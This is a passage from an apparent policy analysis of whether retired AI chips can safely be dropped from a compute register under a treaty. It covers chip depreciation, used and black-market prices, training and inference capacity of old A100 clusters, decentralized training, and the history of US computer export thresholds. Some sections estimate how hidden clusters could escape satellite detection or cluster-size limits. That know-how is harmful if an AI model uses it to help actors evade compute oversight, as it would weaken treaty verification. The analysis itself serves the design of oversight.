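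Mihir Kshirsagar makes a more detailed case for short lives in Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*. He argues that large companies will discard more chips than buyers want, and that each new generation lowers the price of old ones. He also thinks many potential buyers of used chips already have more than they can rent out. As evidence, he cites the fall in the rental price of an H100 from more than $8 an hour to $2.10 by mid-December 2025, when an A100 rented for $1.35. He takes the mid-December rents to be little more than operating costs.

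Electricity can be only a small part of that cost. An A100 draws 400 watts, which at ten cents a kilowatt-hour comes to four cents an hour. Tripling that to allow for cooling and the rest of the server gives twelve cents, against a rent of $1.35 an hour. Staff, buildings, networks and idle hours add to the cost, but the power bill alone was far too small to force A100s out of use.

Kshirsagar is on firmer ground with data centres that cannot get more power. They have to choose which chips to spend it on, and newer ones do more work per watt. The power and performance figures in Epoch AI's data on chip sales allow a rough comparison at 16 bits:

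| Chip | Power, watts | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 400 | 0.32 | 0.8 |
| H100 | 700 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| B300 | 1,400 | 2.5 | 1.8 |

A site with four megawatts for its chips could run 10,000 A100s, equivalent to about 3,150 H100s. If it used the same power for B300s, a 2025 design from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, it would have the equivalent of about 7,200 H100s. So the owner might sensibly get rid of A100s that were still making money.

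The size of the advantage depends on the job. Kshirsagar quotes an index that rates Blackwell chips as roughly 25 times as efficient as the older ones, presumably because it measures something other than 16-bit arithmetic. Cao and colleagues compared used hardware with the current generation on an average electricity grid. The used hardware's total carbon emissions per token (a word or piece of a word) produced were about four times as high for a model with 8 billion parameters and more than 40 times as high for one with 70 billion. They conclude that their old V100s make financial sense only where electricity is cheap.

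A chip that is no longer economic for one owner can still be worth running for another. For example, a company short of power can sell its A100s to a buyer with power to spare. Neither side of the depreciation dispute claims that the chips have stopped working. Inspectors may need to watch a chip more closely once its owner has written its value down to zero, because the owner then has less reason to keep track of it.

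*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), another study of hardware values, similarly attributes most of a chip's loss of value to the release of better hardware. In its model, a chip's value falls by about 28 per cent a year for this reason. The paper treats breakage as minor, partly because Nvidia repairs or replaces defective chips under warranty.

### A smaller share of a larger stock

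The case for forgetting old chips looks strongest when one compares them with the whole installed base. Epoch's sales data show total computing capacity growing by about 3.3 times a year since 2022, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. Epoch did not subtract worn-out chips, because it thinks the loss negligible beside growth that fast. If chips that make up the whole stock today all keep working, their share after t years is

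share = 1 ÷ 3.3^t

which is 30 per cent after one year, 9 per cent after two, 3 per cent after three and 0.8 per cent after four. At the low end of the growth estimate, the share after four years would be 1.9 per cent, and at the high end 0.4 per cent. The chips' capacity has not changed at all in the meantime.

Something close to this happened to Nvidia's Volta generation, which consists mainly of the V100. Epoch's separate estimate of computing capacity from Nvidia chips, converted here into H100-equivalents, runs as follows:

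| Date | Volta capacity, H100-equivalents | Share of all Nvidia capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 65,000 | 96% |
| Early 2021 | 111,000 | 63% |
| Early 2022 | 111,000 | 26% |
| Early 2023 | 101,000 | 11% |
| Early 2024 | 82,000 | 4% |
| Late 2024 | 82,000 | 2% |

Between early 2020 and late 2024, Volta fell from nearly all of total computing capacity to 2 per cent of it, although Volta's own capacity was about a quarter larger at the end than at the beginning. The decline in Volta's capacity after 2022 comes from Epoch's assumption that GPUs last five years on average, with a standard deviation of a year and a half. If they last longer, more Volta capacity remains. Epoch also tried averages of three and nine years and found that the growth of total capacity hardly changed, but the assumed lifespan still matters to an inspector looking for the old chips.

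The A100 has also become a small part of total computing power, though each chip can still do as much as it did in 2023. Epoch's sales figures for 2022 and 2023 include about 900,000 A100s and 120,000 A800s, a version for the Chinese market. Together they have the computing power of about 320,000 H100s. In the third quarter of 2025 alone, Nvidia sold B300s equal to nearly 1.4 million H100s. The H100's share will shrink too, and more chips will be affected, because Nvidia had sold about 3.6 million H100s and H200s (the H200 is an H100 with more memory) by the end of 2024.

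The falling share is reassuring only if the danger is a secret attempt to overtake the leading developers, and only while growth continues. If the production cap in the Scher draft held growth to 20 per cent a year, chips that made up the whole stock at the start would still be 48 per cent of it four years later. Frontier lifespans would presumably lengthen too, because chips fall out of the top ten when somebody builds larger clusters of newer ones. A retirement age based on the past few years would therefore be a mistake in an agreement designed to end the rapid growth of those years.

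### Where used chips go

Nobody has a good count of second-hand AI chips. Cao and colleagues suggest that data centres replace many of their GPUs about every three years, which would put millions on the market in each cycle. But Amazon says it has never retired an A100 server, so practice evidently varies. Epoch estimates that if GPUs stay with their first owner for three years, second-hand ones make up less than a twelfth of all Nvidia capacity. Epoch also says that clusters going offline are harder to track than new ones, so it probably counts some chips twice, once in their old cluster and again in their new one. A chip register would have the same problem unless it recorded every change of owner.

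On the open market, old chips become very cheap. Cao and colleagues gathered second-hand prices as of March 2026, and dividing these by the chips' 16-bit speed gives the cost of one H100's worth of arithmetic:

| Chip | Used price, March 2026 | Chips needed to equal one H100 | Cost per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100, 16 GB | $60 | 7.9 | about $480 |
| A100, 40 GB | $1,900 | 3.2 | about $6,000 |
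| H100 | $18,500 | 1 | $18,500 |

The V100 cost $10,000 when it came out in 2018. Its price has since fallen 99.4 per cent to $60, which makes it obsolete in any ordinary commercial sense. The table overstates its usefulness, since eight V100s need more power than one H100, have slower memory and spend more time passing data among themselves. Yet the low price gives inspectors a reason to worry more about V100s, because somebody who cannot get new chips can afford a large stockpile of them. Cao and colleagues paid $32,000 in 2024 for their 128-chip cluster, including servers and networking, and estimated that building it again in March 2026 would cost $22,000.

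They also fitted a curve to the prices, in which P₀ is the launch price and t the age in months:

P(t) = P₀ × e^(−(t/τ)^β)

For the A100, P₀ is $12,000, τ is 61.7 and β is 4.66. Because β is greater than 1, the price falls faster as the chip ages. The curve gives a price of about $720 in October 2026, when the A100 was 77 months old.

In that same month, Core 4 Solutions listed a used supercomputer on eBay for $59.7 million, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay*. It had 300 racks holding 9,600 A100s and 4,200 AMD processors. The asking price comes to about $6,200 per A100. That figure includes the other equipment, and sellers can ask whatever they like, so it doesn't prove the chips were worth that much. But it is more than eight times the value the curve gives, and close to the $5,800 that Cao and colleagues list elsewhere for a used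 A100 without a server. By the usual 16-bit conversion, the cluster equals about 3,000 H100s, which is roughly 190 times the size at which the Scher draft would require a declared facility and large enough for a serious training run.

Buying on this scale is also becoming routine. In July 2026, Compute Exchange, which had previously dealt in rented GPU capacity, opened a marketplace for used H100s and A100s. Buyers state what they want, and the company finds suppliers and helps with shipping. According to SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026), requests have ranged from hundreds of GPUs to tens of thousands. This is some evidence against Kshirsagar's worry about a shortage of buyers, though requests are not sales and the company has an interest in making the market sound busy. Organised markets have a clear advantage over private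 deals for compute accounting because a broker keeps records that an inspector could ask to see.

### Old chips in a shortage

In China, by contrast, prices have risen. American export controls prevent Chinese companies from buying most of Nvidia's best chips legally, and many get them from smugglers instead. James (2026), in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, reported in June that the price of five-year-old A100 servers had tripled there, to as much as $82,000, after a crackdown on smuggling and a customs freeze. Buyers were also using gaming cards for AI work. If the servers held the usual eight chips, that is about $10,000 a chip, close to the launch price of $12,000. Elsewhere, eight used A100s without a server cost at most $46,400, based on figures that Cao and colleagues collected three months earlier.

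Prices rose first for new chips. TechNews' *美管制難擋中企強勁需求，輝達 AI 晶片黑市價翻倍* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of a Financial Times investigation, reported that a B300 server cost 4 million yuan (somewhat under $600,000) six months before June and that black-market prices had since more than doubled. The price had reached $3 million by early December, according to 方's *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (2026), which draws on the South China Morning Post. Resellers in Shenzhen had run out of B300s, and customers who wanted chips immediately had to take H200s, H100s or even A100s.

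Renting has become harder for Chinese companies too. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department introduced a rule to stop them using advanced chips remotely in foreign data centres. B300 rents in China rose by nearly 10 per cent from the middle of the month. In the United States, where chips are easier to get, the rent for a B300 fell from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19 in late November.

The shortage also makes broken equipment valuable. For its 2025 film *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET*, GamersNexus visited independent repair shops in China that remove silicon from the dead circuit boards of banned GPUs and rebuild cards by hand. In Titan's failed boards, the faulty parts were resistors, and the processors beside them may still have worked. A board's failure to start is therefore weak evidence that its chip is dead, and an owner who sends a thousand failed boards for scrap may be supplying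 somebody with several hundred working processors.

China's market offers the closest available evidence, though imperfect, of what would happen under an agreement that restricted new chips. A sudden crackdown can push prices above the level where they would settle, and supply can recover. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have begun shifting their 2027 hardware budgets towards Chinese-made chips, which may eventually make old A100s unattractive again. But an agreement that capped production everywhere would leave buyers without that alternative, so they would have more reason to keep old chips running and repair broken ones.

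Chips become obsolete quickly in a market where better ones keep arriving and anyone can buy them, but that is a poor guide to what a chip is worth to someone who cannot get a better one. In December 2025, A100 rents were so low that Kshirsagar described the hardware as practically being given away. A register that had released A100s on that evidence would have lost track of them six months before buyers in China were paying close to the original price.

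## What large numbers of older chips can still do

A single A100 adds little to the risk from dangerous AI, but buyers can get old chips by the thousand, as the eBay listing of 9,600 A100s showed. Before removing such a batch from the register, inspectors would want to know what the chips could do together. They can estimate this with simple arithmetic, then use recent engineering results to judge how well the estimate holds for chips that are old, mismatched or scattered.

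### The number of chips a job needs

The number of chips needed for a training run is

N = C ÷ (P × u × T)

C is the number of operations in the run, in FLOP. P is the chip's top speed, in FLOP/s, and T is the time available, in seconds. The utilisation, u, is the share of the top speed that the chips achieve in practice. Developers usually estimate C as 6 × parameters × tokens, where the parameters are the numbers that a model learns. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token, so the estimate for them includes only these active parameters.

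The table gives the formula's results for a 90-day run at 40 per cent utilisation. The speeds are for "dense" 16-bit arithmetic and exclude the doubling that Nvidia advertises for calculations that skip zeros.

| Chip | Speed, trillion FLOP/s | Chips equal to 16 H100s | Chips for 10^24 FLOP | Chips for 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 125 | 127 | 2,570 | 25,700 |
| A100 | 312 | 51 | 1,030 | 10,300 |
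| H100 | 989 | 16 | 325 | 3,250 |

About a thousand A100s could reach the training limit in the Scher draft within three months. The cluster on eBay was more than nine times that size. At 40 per cent utilisation, its 9,600 chips would do about 1.2 × 10^18 operations a second (9,600 × 312 trillion × 0.4).

For comparison, Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and training gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, took about 5 × 10^24. In August 2026, a group with roots at Stanford University began training Marin 535B, publishing its data and methods as it went. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) describes a model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, and a planned training run of 18 trillion tokens over about three months. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) gives the total training compute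 as about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

| Training run | FLOP | Time on 9,600 A100s |
|---|---|---|
| Limit in the Scher draft | 10^24 | 10 days |
| Marin 535B | 2.7 × 10^24 | 26 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10^24 | 39 days |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5 × 10^24 | 48 days |
| Ten times the limit | 10^25 | 97 days |
| A hundred times the limit | 10^26 | 2.6 years |

The cluster could not compete with the leading developers. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) put the largest AI data centres at about 3 × 10^20 useful operations a second, 250 times the cluster's rate. But the cluster could train several models a year of the kind that the Scher draft would ban.

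The assumed 40 per cent utilisation may be too high. Huxiu reports that Marin runs on eleven Nvidia cabinets of 72 chips each, 792 in all. Each chip can do about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second, so finishing in 90 days implies a utilisation of only about 18 per cent. At that rate the 9,600 A100s would need 60 days for the same run instead of 26, which is still practical.

### What the formula leaves out

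Memory is the most obvious omission. During training, the chips have to store the parameters, the corrections to them and some running averages, typically about 16 bytes per parameter in total. For Marin that is roughly 8.6 terabytes, enough to fill 107 80-gigabyte A100s or 535 16-gigabyte V100s before counting any intermediate results. A buyer with fewer chips could not train the model in the ordinary way, even with unlimited time.

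A large batch of old chips has more total memory than newer chips with the same combined speed, because arithmetic speeds have risen much faster than memory sizes. Fifty-one 80-gigabyte A100s match the speed of 16 H100s but have more than three times their memory. Fewer old chips are therefore needed to reach a limit on memory than an equivalent limit on speed. If the limits were set at the totals for 16 H100s, 16 of these A100s would reach the memory limit, but it would take 51 to reach the speed limit.

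Older chips are at a disadvantage because they lack newer number formats. The A100 cannot do 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, which doubles the H100's speed. Matching 16 H100s therefore takes about 101 A100s if the H100s use that format, and about 51 if they don't. The V100 also lacks bfloat16, the 16-bit format that most developers now use for training. It can use an older 16-bit format, but that format covers a narrower range of values and needs more care to keep training stable.

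Software can matter more than the age of the chip. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes how a European consortium prepared to train a 952-billion-parameter model on JUPITER, a public supercomputer in Germany. JUPITER was designed for science in general, and some of its connections are slow by AI standards. The link from each chip to other servers is 36 times slower than the link to its own host processor. At first each chip processed 90 tokens a second. The engineers raised this to about 1,300 by cutting the traffic between chips, moving some data into the host processors' memory and reordering operations.

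With 32.8 billion active parameters, those rates correspond to utilisations of about 2 and 26 per cent, not counting some extra computation that long texts require. In the formula, this improvement has the same effect as using fourteen times as many chips. The 9,600 A100s would need more than six months to reach 10^24 FLOP at 2 per cent utilisation, and about 15 days at 26 per cent. An inspector who sees old chips running at low utilisation should not assume that it will stay low.

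Manufacturers eventually stop supporting old hardware. CUDA 13, the 2025 version of the software that most programs for Nvidia chips depend on, no longer supports the V100. Owners can keep using earlier versions, but they have to adapt new programs themselves.

The formula also treats chips as independent, but chips in a training run have to keep exchanging results. For a run of fixed length, using more chips means moving more data every second, both within each chip and between chips. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that, with the technology of the time, an efficient three-month run could reach about 2 × 10^28 FLOP before data movement became the limit. That is 20,000 times the limit in the Scher draft, so data movement does little to keep runs below a threshold that low. Old chips reach the data movement limit sooner than new ones because it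 takes more of them to do the same job.

Failures also become more frequent as a cluster grows. If each chip causes a stop once every nine years on average, as Meta's H100s did, a cluster of 9,600 stops about every eight hours. If each old chip causes a stop once a year, the cluster stops every 55 minutes. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues at Google, 2026) simulated the once-a-year rate for much larger clusters. With 150,000 chips, an ordinary training system spent 72 per cent of its time on useful work. The share rose to 88 per cent if the system could drop failed chips and continue with the rest. A cluster of 9,600 would presumably lose much less time, so unreliable chips would slow training rather than prevent it.

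Power is a harder problem. A three-month run on the eBay cluster would use over 8 gigawatt-hours for the chips alone, nearly twice what H100s would need at the same speed. An owner with a secret project might be willing to pay for the electricity, but the heat would make the site easier to find.

### Training across slow links and mixed chips

The eBay cluster was for sale as a working machine. Somebody who gathered chips from many sellers might have to leave them in different buildings, connected only by the internet. Chips exchange hundreds of gigabytes a second within a server and tens of gigabytes a second between servers in a data centre, while a home internet connection uploads a few megabytes a second.

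Such a connection is far too slow for the standard training method, in which all the chips share their results after every step. Epoch AI calculated that for a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, each exchange over links of 60 megabits a second would take about eight days. Training needs roughly 235,000 exchanges, so the whole run would take about 5,000 years.

Researchers have got round this mainly by making the exchanges less frequent and smaller. In a family of methods called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for dozens or hundreds of steps, then sends the others a summary of how its copy has changed. The sites average the summaries, update their copies and start again. They can also shrink each summary by sending only the largest changes, rounded to a few bits, and adding whatever they left out to the next summary.

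*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes what was then the largest training run to use this approach, for a model with 72 billion parameters trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. Up to 20 participants contributed at a time, each with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips and an ordinary internet link. They compressed their summaries more than 146-fold. In each round the chips computed for 20 minutes and communicated for 70 seconds, so they were computing about 94.5 per cent of the time. An earlier project, INTELLECT-1, reached 82 per cent with a model a seventh of the size. These percentages are not the u in the formula, because a chip can be busy and still run well below its top speed.

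The finished model did about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data centre. It scored 67.1 per cent against 65.6 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 80.6 against 84.3 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and the training data differ, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much the slow links reduced quality. Training took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly half the limit in the Scher draft. The chips were new, but together they were only about as fast as a thousand A100s.

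Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, provide the best evidence for weaker and more varied hardware. Over 40 days, 330 contributed machines, most with consumer graphics cards, trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. The system divided the model into seven stages, so no machine had to hold all of it. Each batch of text passed through one machine per stage, and the system compressed the data sent between machines about a hundredfold. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times without stopping the run.

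The pooled hardware achieved 63 per cent of the efficiency of a cluster of H100s, measured in tokens for each unit of computing power. Its utilisation was about 22 per cent, against 34 per cent for the H100s. In smaller tests, with a model of a billion parameters, training also tolerated a tenfold difference in speed between participants. An H100 is about eight times as fast as a V100, so in principle both could take part in the same run. However, the model trained at 63 per cent efficiency was small, taking about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP to train, and nobody has shown that the same efficiency would hold for a run 40 times larger.

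Companies have their own reasons to mix generations of chips. Douillard and colleagues trained a model with 2 billion parameters on two generations of Google's own AI chip, the TPU. The slowest groups of chips naturally trailed the fastest by 18 per cent, and the researchers added a further 10 per cent of variation. When every group had to wait for the slowest, useful work took up 84 per cent of the time. When a central coordinator waited only briefly for late results and accepted whatever was ready, the figure rose to 100 per cent and the model was about as good. The researchers say this would let developers put older chips to use. Their experiments covered models of up to 9 billion parameters, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a run with 12 billion across four regions of the United States, connected by links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second.

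Poor hardware can also be used to adapt existing models. In *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes*, Ramasinghe, Siriwardhana and colleagues (2026) continued training finished models over links of about 200 megabits a second. Compressing the traffic made training more than 40 times as fast, with results as good as without compression. This is relevant to the Scher draft's lower limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of existing models, which takes a tenth as many chips to reach.

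Spreading a run over more sites wastes computation, because their copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one site to eight had the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If each further eightfold increase has the same effect, 64 sites need 2.25 times as much computation as one site, and 10,000 sites need about six times as much. The 9,600 A100s, divided among 64 sites, would then take about 22 days instead of ten to match a single-site run of 10^24 FLOP. This rule is an extrapolation from small experiments, and Epoch calls it naive.

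Slow links therefore make scattered chips less efficient but no longer prevent them from working together. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) concludes that thresholds based only on cluster size can be evaded, and recommends adding memory limits and tracking of individual chips.

The number of chips that organisers can attract has so far limited internet training, but a government with a warehouse of retired chips would not have to recruit volunteers. Epoch AI found in a December 2025 survey that the largest internet training runs had used about a thousandth of the compute used for the largest models. The biggest active network did 9 × 10^17 useful operations a second, rather less than the eBay cluster could do at 40 per cent utilisation. Epoch expected these projects to stay behind the leading developers for the rest of the decade, although they had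 been growing about twentyfold a year.

### Running a finished model

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. The largest models that anyone can download take up about a terabyte. Thirteen 80-gigabyte A100s could hold one, and two ordinary eight-chip servers would leave some memory free for the computation. The eBay cluster could run about 600 copies at once if its A100s had 80 gigabytes each, or about 300 if they had 40.

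The copies don't have to communicate, because each one answers its own users. If a chip fails, only the work on that copy stops. A model that is not learning also has no corrections or running averages to store. Downloading a one-terabyte model over a link of 200 megabits a second takes about 11 hours, but the owner does this only once. After that, the link carries only questions and answers, at a few bytes per token. In training, the sites have to keep exchanging information about the whole model until the run ends.

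Sending text to and from a group of chips takes so much less data than training a model across many groups that Scher and Thiergart suggest using the difference for verification. Inspectors could let a group of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but restrict their connection to the outside. Text could still pass through, but the group couldn't exchange enough data to contribute efficiently to a larger training run. The method works only on chips that inspectors can still access.

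The boundary between running and training a model has also become less clear. Developers now improve models by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a problem and learns from the better ones. Producing the attempts only requires running the model, and scattered machines can do this with a slightly outdated copy. Epoch AI describes how INTELLECT-2 coordinated more than 800 machines in this way. Generating the attempts used four times as much compute as learning from them. Old chips could do most of the computing for such a job, while a few better ones did the rest.

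Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. That leaves a factor of nearly 1.8 for other causes, presumably including better software, some of which old chips could use too.

Barnett concludes that governments should prevent the training of catastrophically dangerous models, because once one exists they would have to monitor even the small clusters able to run it. The same reasoning applies to the release of old chips. A hundred A100s are too few to train a large model in any reasonable time, so a register set up to limit training might safely omit them. But if somebody leaked a dangerous model the following year, those chips could run six copies of it. They would run it slowly and use a lot of electricity, but that may not deter a government or criminal group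 that has no other way to use the model.

### Better algorithms make old chips more useful

So far C has been a fixed number, but it falls as algorithms improve. If the computation needed for a given level of capability falls r-fold every year, then after t years

N(t) = N(0) ÷ r^t

At r = 3, the number of chips needed for a given task falls 81-fold in four years. Breakage does little to offset this. If a tenth of the remaining chips in a batch fail each year, about two-thirds of the batch still works after four years, and together those chips can do a task that would have taken 53 times as many chips as the original batch had four years earlier.

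The rate is very uncertain, and Barnett cites estimates from 3 to 60. The table shows how many A100s, running for 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation, would be needed to match a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today. It includes a rate of 10 as a middle case.

| Years from now | r = 3 | r = 10 | r = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 103,000 | 103,000 | 103,000 |
| 1 | 34,000 | 10,300 | 1,700 |
| 2 | 11,500 | 1,030 | 29 |
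| 3 | 3,800 | 103 | fewer than 1 |
| 4 | 1,270 | 10 | fewer than 1 |

The eBay cluster would be large enough after about 26 months at the lowest rate, 12 months at the middle rate and 7 months at the highest. The last two entries for r = 60 are hard to believe because a capable model still has to fit in memory, which is a good reason not to extend the fastest estimates over several years. The spread between the estimates matters more than any single figure, since a regulator who released a batch of chips assuming r was 3 would have underestimated its usefulness after two years by a factor of 11 if the true rate was 10.

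Old chips may not get the full benefit of new algorithms. Before starting on the 535-billion-parameter model, the Marin team tested a recipe that replaced its earlier design with a mixture of experts. The new recipe was 6.7 times as efficient in theory, but Hall reports that it was only 3.6 times as efficient on TPU v4, an older Google chip. If old hardware got only about half of every such improvement, the usefulness of a released batch would still rise quickly, though more slowly than the published values of r suggest. This is one team's result, and better software might have narrowed the gap.

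An agreement could also try to lower r. The Scher draft restricts research that makes AI more capable, and Barnett thinks governments would probably need some such restrictions to hold AI back for more than a few months. If the restrictions worked perfectly, r would fall to 1 and chips judged harmless would stay harmless, at least for training. But research is harder to inspect than hardware, and nobody can take back a published method. Without good evidence that the restrictions are working, it would be rash to assume a low r when deciding which chips to retire.

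### How large a hidden cluster could be

If released chips ended up in a secret cluster, someone would have to find it. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how small a facility can be before each way of enforcing an agreement stops working, which they call its breaking point. They divided enforcement into three tasks: preventing monitored chips from being used to break the rules, ensuring that new chips are monitored, and finding chips that are already hidden. As the amount of compute that matters shrinks, they expect finding hidden chips to fail first and the other two tasks to remain manageable.

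Their reasons are mostly about cooling. A site with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 megawatts of heat. Its computers would fit into about 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a tower on such a small building looks odd from above. A site with 1,000 H100s can use air-cooled units like those on hospitals and supermarkets. A site with 100 fits into a 12-metre container, and its cooling looks like ordinary air conditioning.

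The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single study, in which a program searched satellite images for data centres. The program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. Electricity records would be of limited help, because by one estimate the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. All this applies to sites that nobody is trying to hide. If sites are deliberately concealed, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

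What the satellite picks up is heat, so the limit in chips depends on how efficient they are. Koopmanschap and Barten's figures allow one kilowatt per H100, about 1.4 times what the chip itself draws. The same ratio gives these limits for other chips:

| Chip | Chips in a 10-megawatt site | H100-equivalents | Days to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 23,300 | 2,900 | 99 |
| A100 | 17,500 | 5,500 | 53 |
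| H100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 29 |
| B300 | 5,000 | 12,500 | 23 |

Old chips are thus easier to find than new ones of the same total speed. This advantage is limited, because a site of A100s just under the limit could pass 10^24 FLOP in less than a week. The eBay cluster's chips would draw 3.8 megawatts, and the whole site would draw about 5.5 megawatts at the same ratio, little more than half the limit. Even if the site used three times as much power as the chips alone, it would draw 11.5 megawatts, just above the limit. Satellites could easily miss the cluster, and very probably would if the owner split it between two buildings.

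Old chips also weaken the case for monitoring inside declared facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten expect such monitoring to keep working at low thresholds partly because they leave out "legacy" chips, which have no built-in security features. They suggest that measuring a chip's power use and network traffic from outside might make up for this, but leave open whether it would work in every case. An A100 that returned to a declared site after some years off the register would therefore be among the harder chips to monitor.

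Their ownership figures give a rough ceiling on how many chips hidden clusters could contain. Of the 4.5 million chips that Epoch AI could not assign to particular companies, 1.12 million are attributed to China as a whole. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. The eBay cluster would make up less than 1 per cent of that million.

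This ceiling is useful only if it falls as inspectors trace more chips. Nvidia sold about a million A100s and A800s in 2022 and 2023 alone, so a rule that released them all without requiring further reports of their location could roughly double the number of chips whose location is unknown.

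## How export controls on computers dropped older machines

No government has yet removed old AI chips from a register, but the United States did something similar with whole computers in the 1990s. It controlled exports of machines above a certain speed, and as computers got faster, it had to keep deciding which ones to stop controlling.

The controls date from 1949, when the United States and its allies set up a committee called CoCom to keep militarily useful goods from communist countries. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study funded by the US government, describes how the system developed. Until the mid-1980s, nearly every computer sold to those countries needed official approval. By then manufacturers around the world were making personal computers by the million, and in January 1985 the Commerce Department stopped trying to control the simpler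 ones.

Supercomputers were still controlled. From 1984, the United States and Japan jointly restricted a list of the ten or so fastest machines, and in 1991 they replaced the list with a performance threshold. Unlike such a list, which can drop old machines as new ones arrive, a threshold stays the same until somebody changes it.

### Measuring a computer's performance

The 1991 threshold used a score called composite theoretical performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (Mtops). Officials could calculate it from a computer's specifications without running any programs. They took the speed of each processor, adjusted it for the number of bits in each word of data, and combined the processors with some allowance for the connections between them. For a word of L bits, the adjustment was

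1/3 + L/96

so a 64-bit operation counted in full and a 32-bit operation counted as two-thirds. A Cray C90 supercomputer scored 1,437 Mtops with one processor and 21,125 with sixteen, about 14.7 times as much.

The score was easy to calculate but left out a lot. Goodman and colleagues cite a NASA test in which slightly over half of a standard set of programs needed more memory than any of the laboratory's workstations had. GAO, Congress's investigative agency, reported in *Export Controls* (2000) that computers' real performance could differ by a factor of two from what their scores implied.

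The table shows the main thresholds for sales to countries such as China and Russia. The figures for 1991 and 1994 come from Goodman and colleagues, and the others come from GAO's reports.

| Date | Threshold, Mtops | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | Supercomputers needing special safeguards |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | Supercomputers needing special safeguards |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Civilian buyers (2,000 for military ones) |
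| February 2000 | 20,000 | Civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | All buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | All buyers |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | All buyers |

The threshold rose 974-fold in ten and a half years, doubling about every 13 months. A machine just above the threshold in 1991 was about a thousandth as fast as the 2002 threshold.

A new measure, adjusted peak performance (APP), arrived in April 2006 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the export control forum that succeeded CoCom, had agreed on it the previous December. APP counts only additions and multiplications of floating-point numbers with at least 64 bits:

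APP = Σ (W × R)

R is a processor's top speed in trillions of operations per second. W is 0.9 for a vector processor, which applies one instruction to a whole row of numbers, and 0.3 for any other kind. The result is in weighted teraflops. The threshold began at 0.75 and had reached 12.5 by 2016, when the Bureau of Industry and Security published *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation*. APP suits weather models and weapons simulations, but it doesn't count the 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic that AI chips mostly do.

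### The lower bound of controllability

Goodman and colleagues wanted a way to set the threshold that officials could defend and repeat. They argued that controls on fast computers make sense only if some important military problems can't be solved properly without such a computer, some hostile countries have the skill to use one, and there is a practical way to keep it from them. They based the threshold's lower bound on the limits of what governments could control and its upper bound on what military users needed.

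They called the floor the lower bound of controllability. In symbols, for year t it is

L(t) = the larger of U(t − 2) and F(t)

U(t − 2) is the score of the fastest hard-to-control Western machine that was already on sale two years earlier. F(t) is the score of the fastest machine available in the countries of concern from sources outside Western control.

Whether a machine was hard to control was partly a matter of judgement. Goodman and colleagues looked for machines that were small, cheap in their basic version, easy to upgrade, numerous and sold through dealers. Older machines were also harder to control because owners resell them and manufacturers lose track of them. The two-year delay allowed time for sales to build up and a second-hand market to form.

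They scored each machine at its largest possible size, since a buyer could import a small version and add processors later. In 1994, for example, Silicon Graphics sold its PowerChallenge for $128,000 with two processors and $1.2 million with 18. Such machines set the floor because computers built in Russia, China and India had fallen behind them. The floor was about 4,200 Mtops for 1995, 4,800 for 1996 and 7,600 for 1997.

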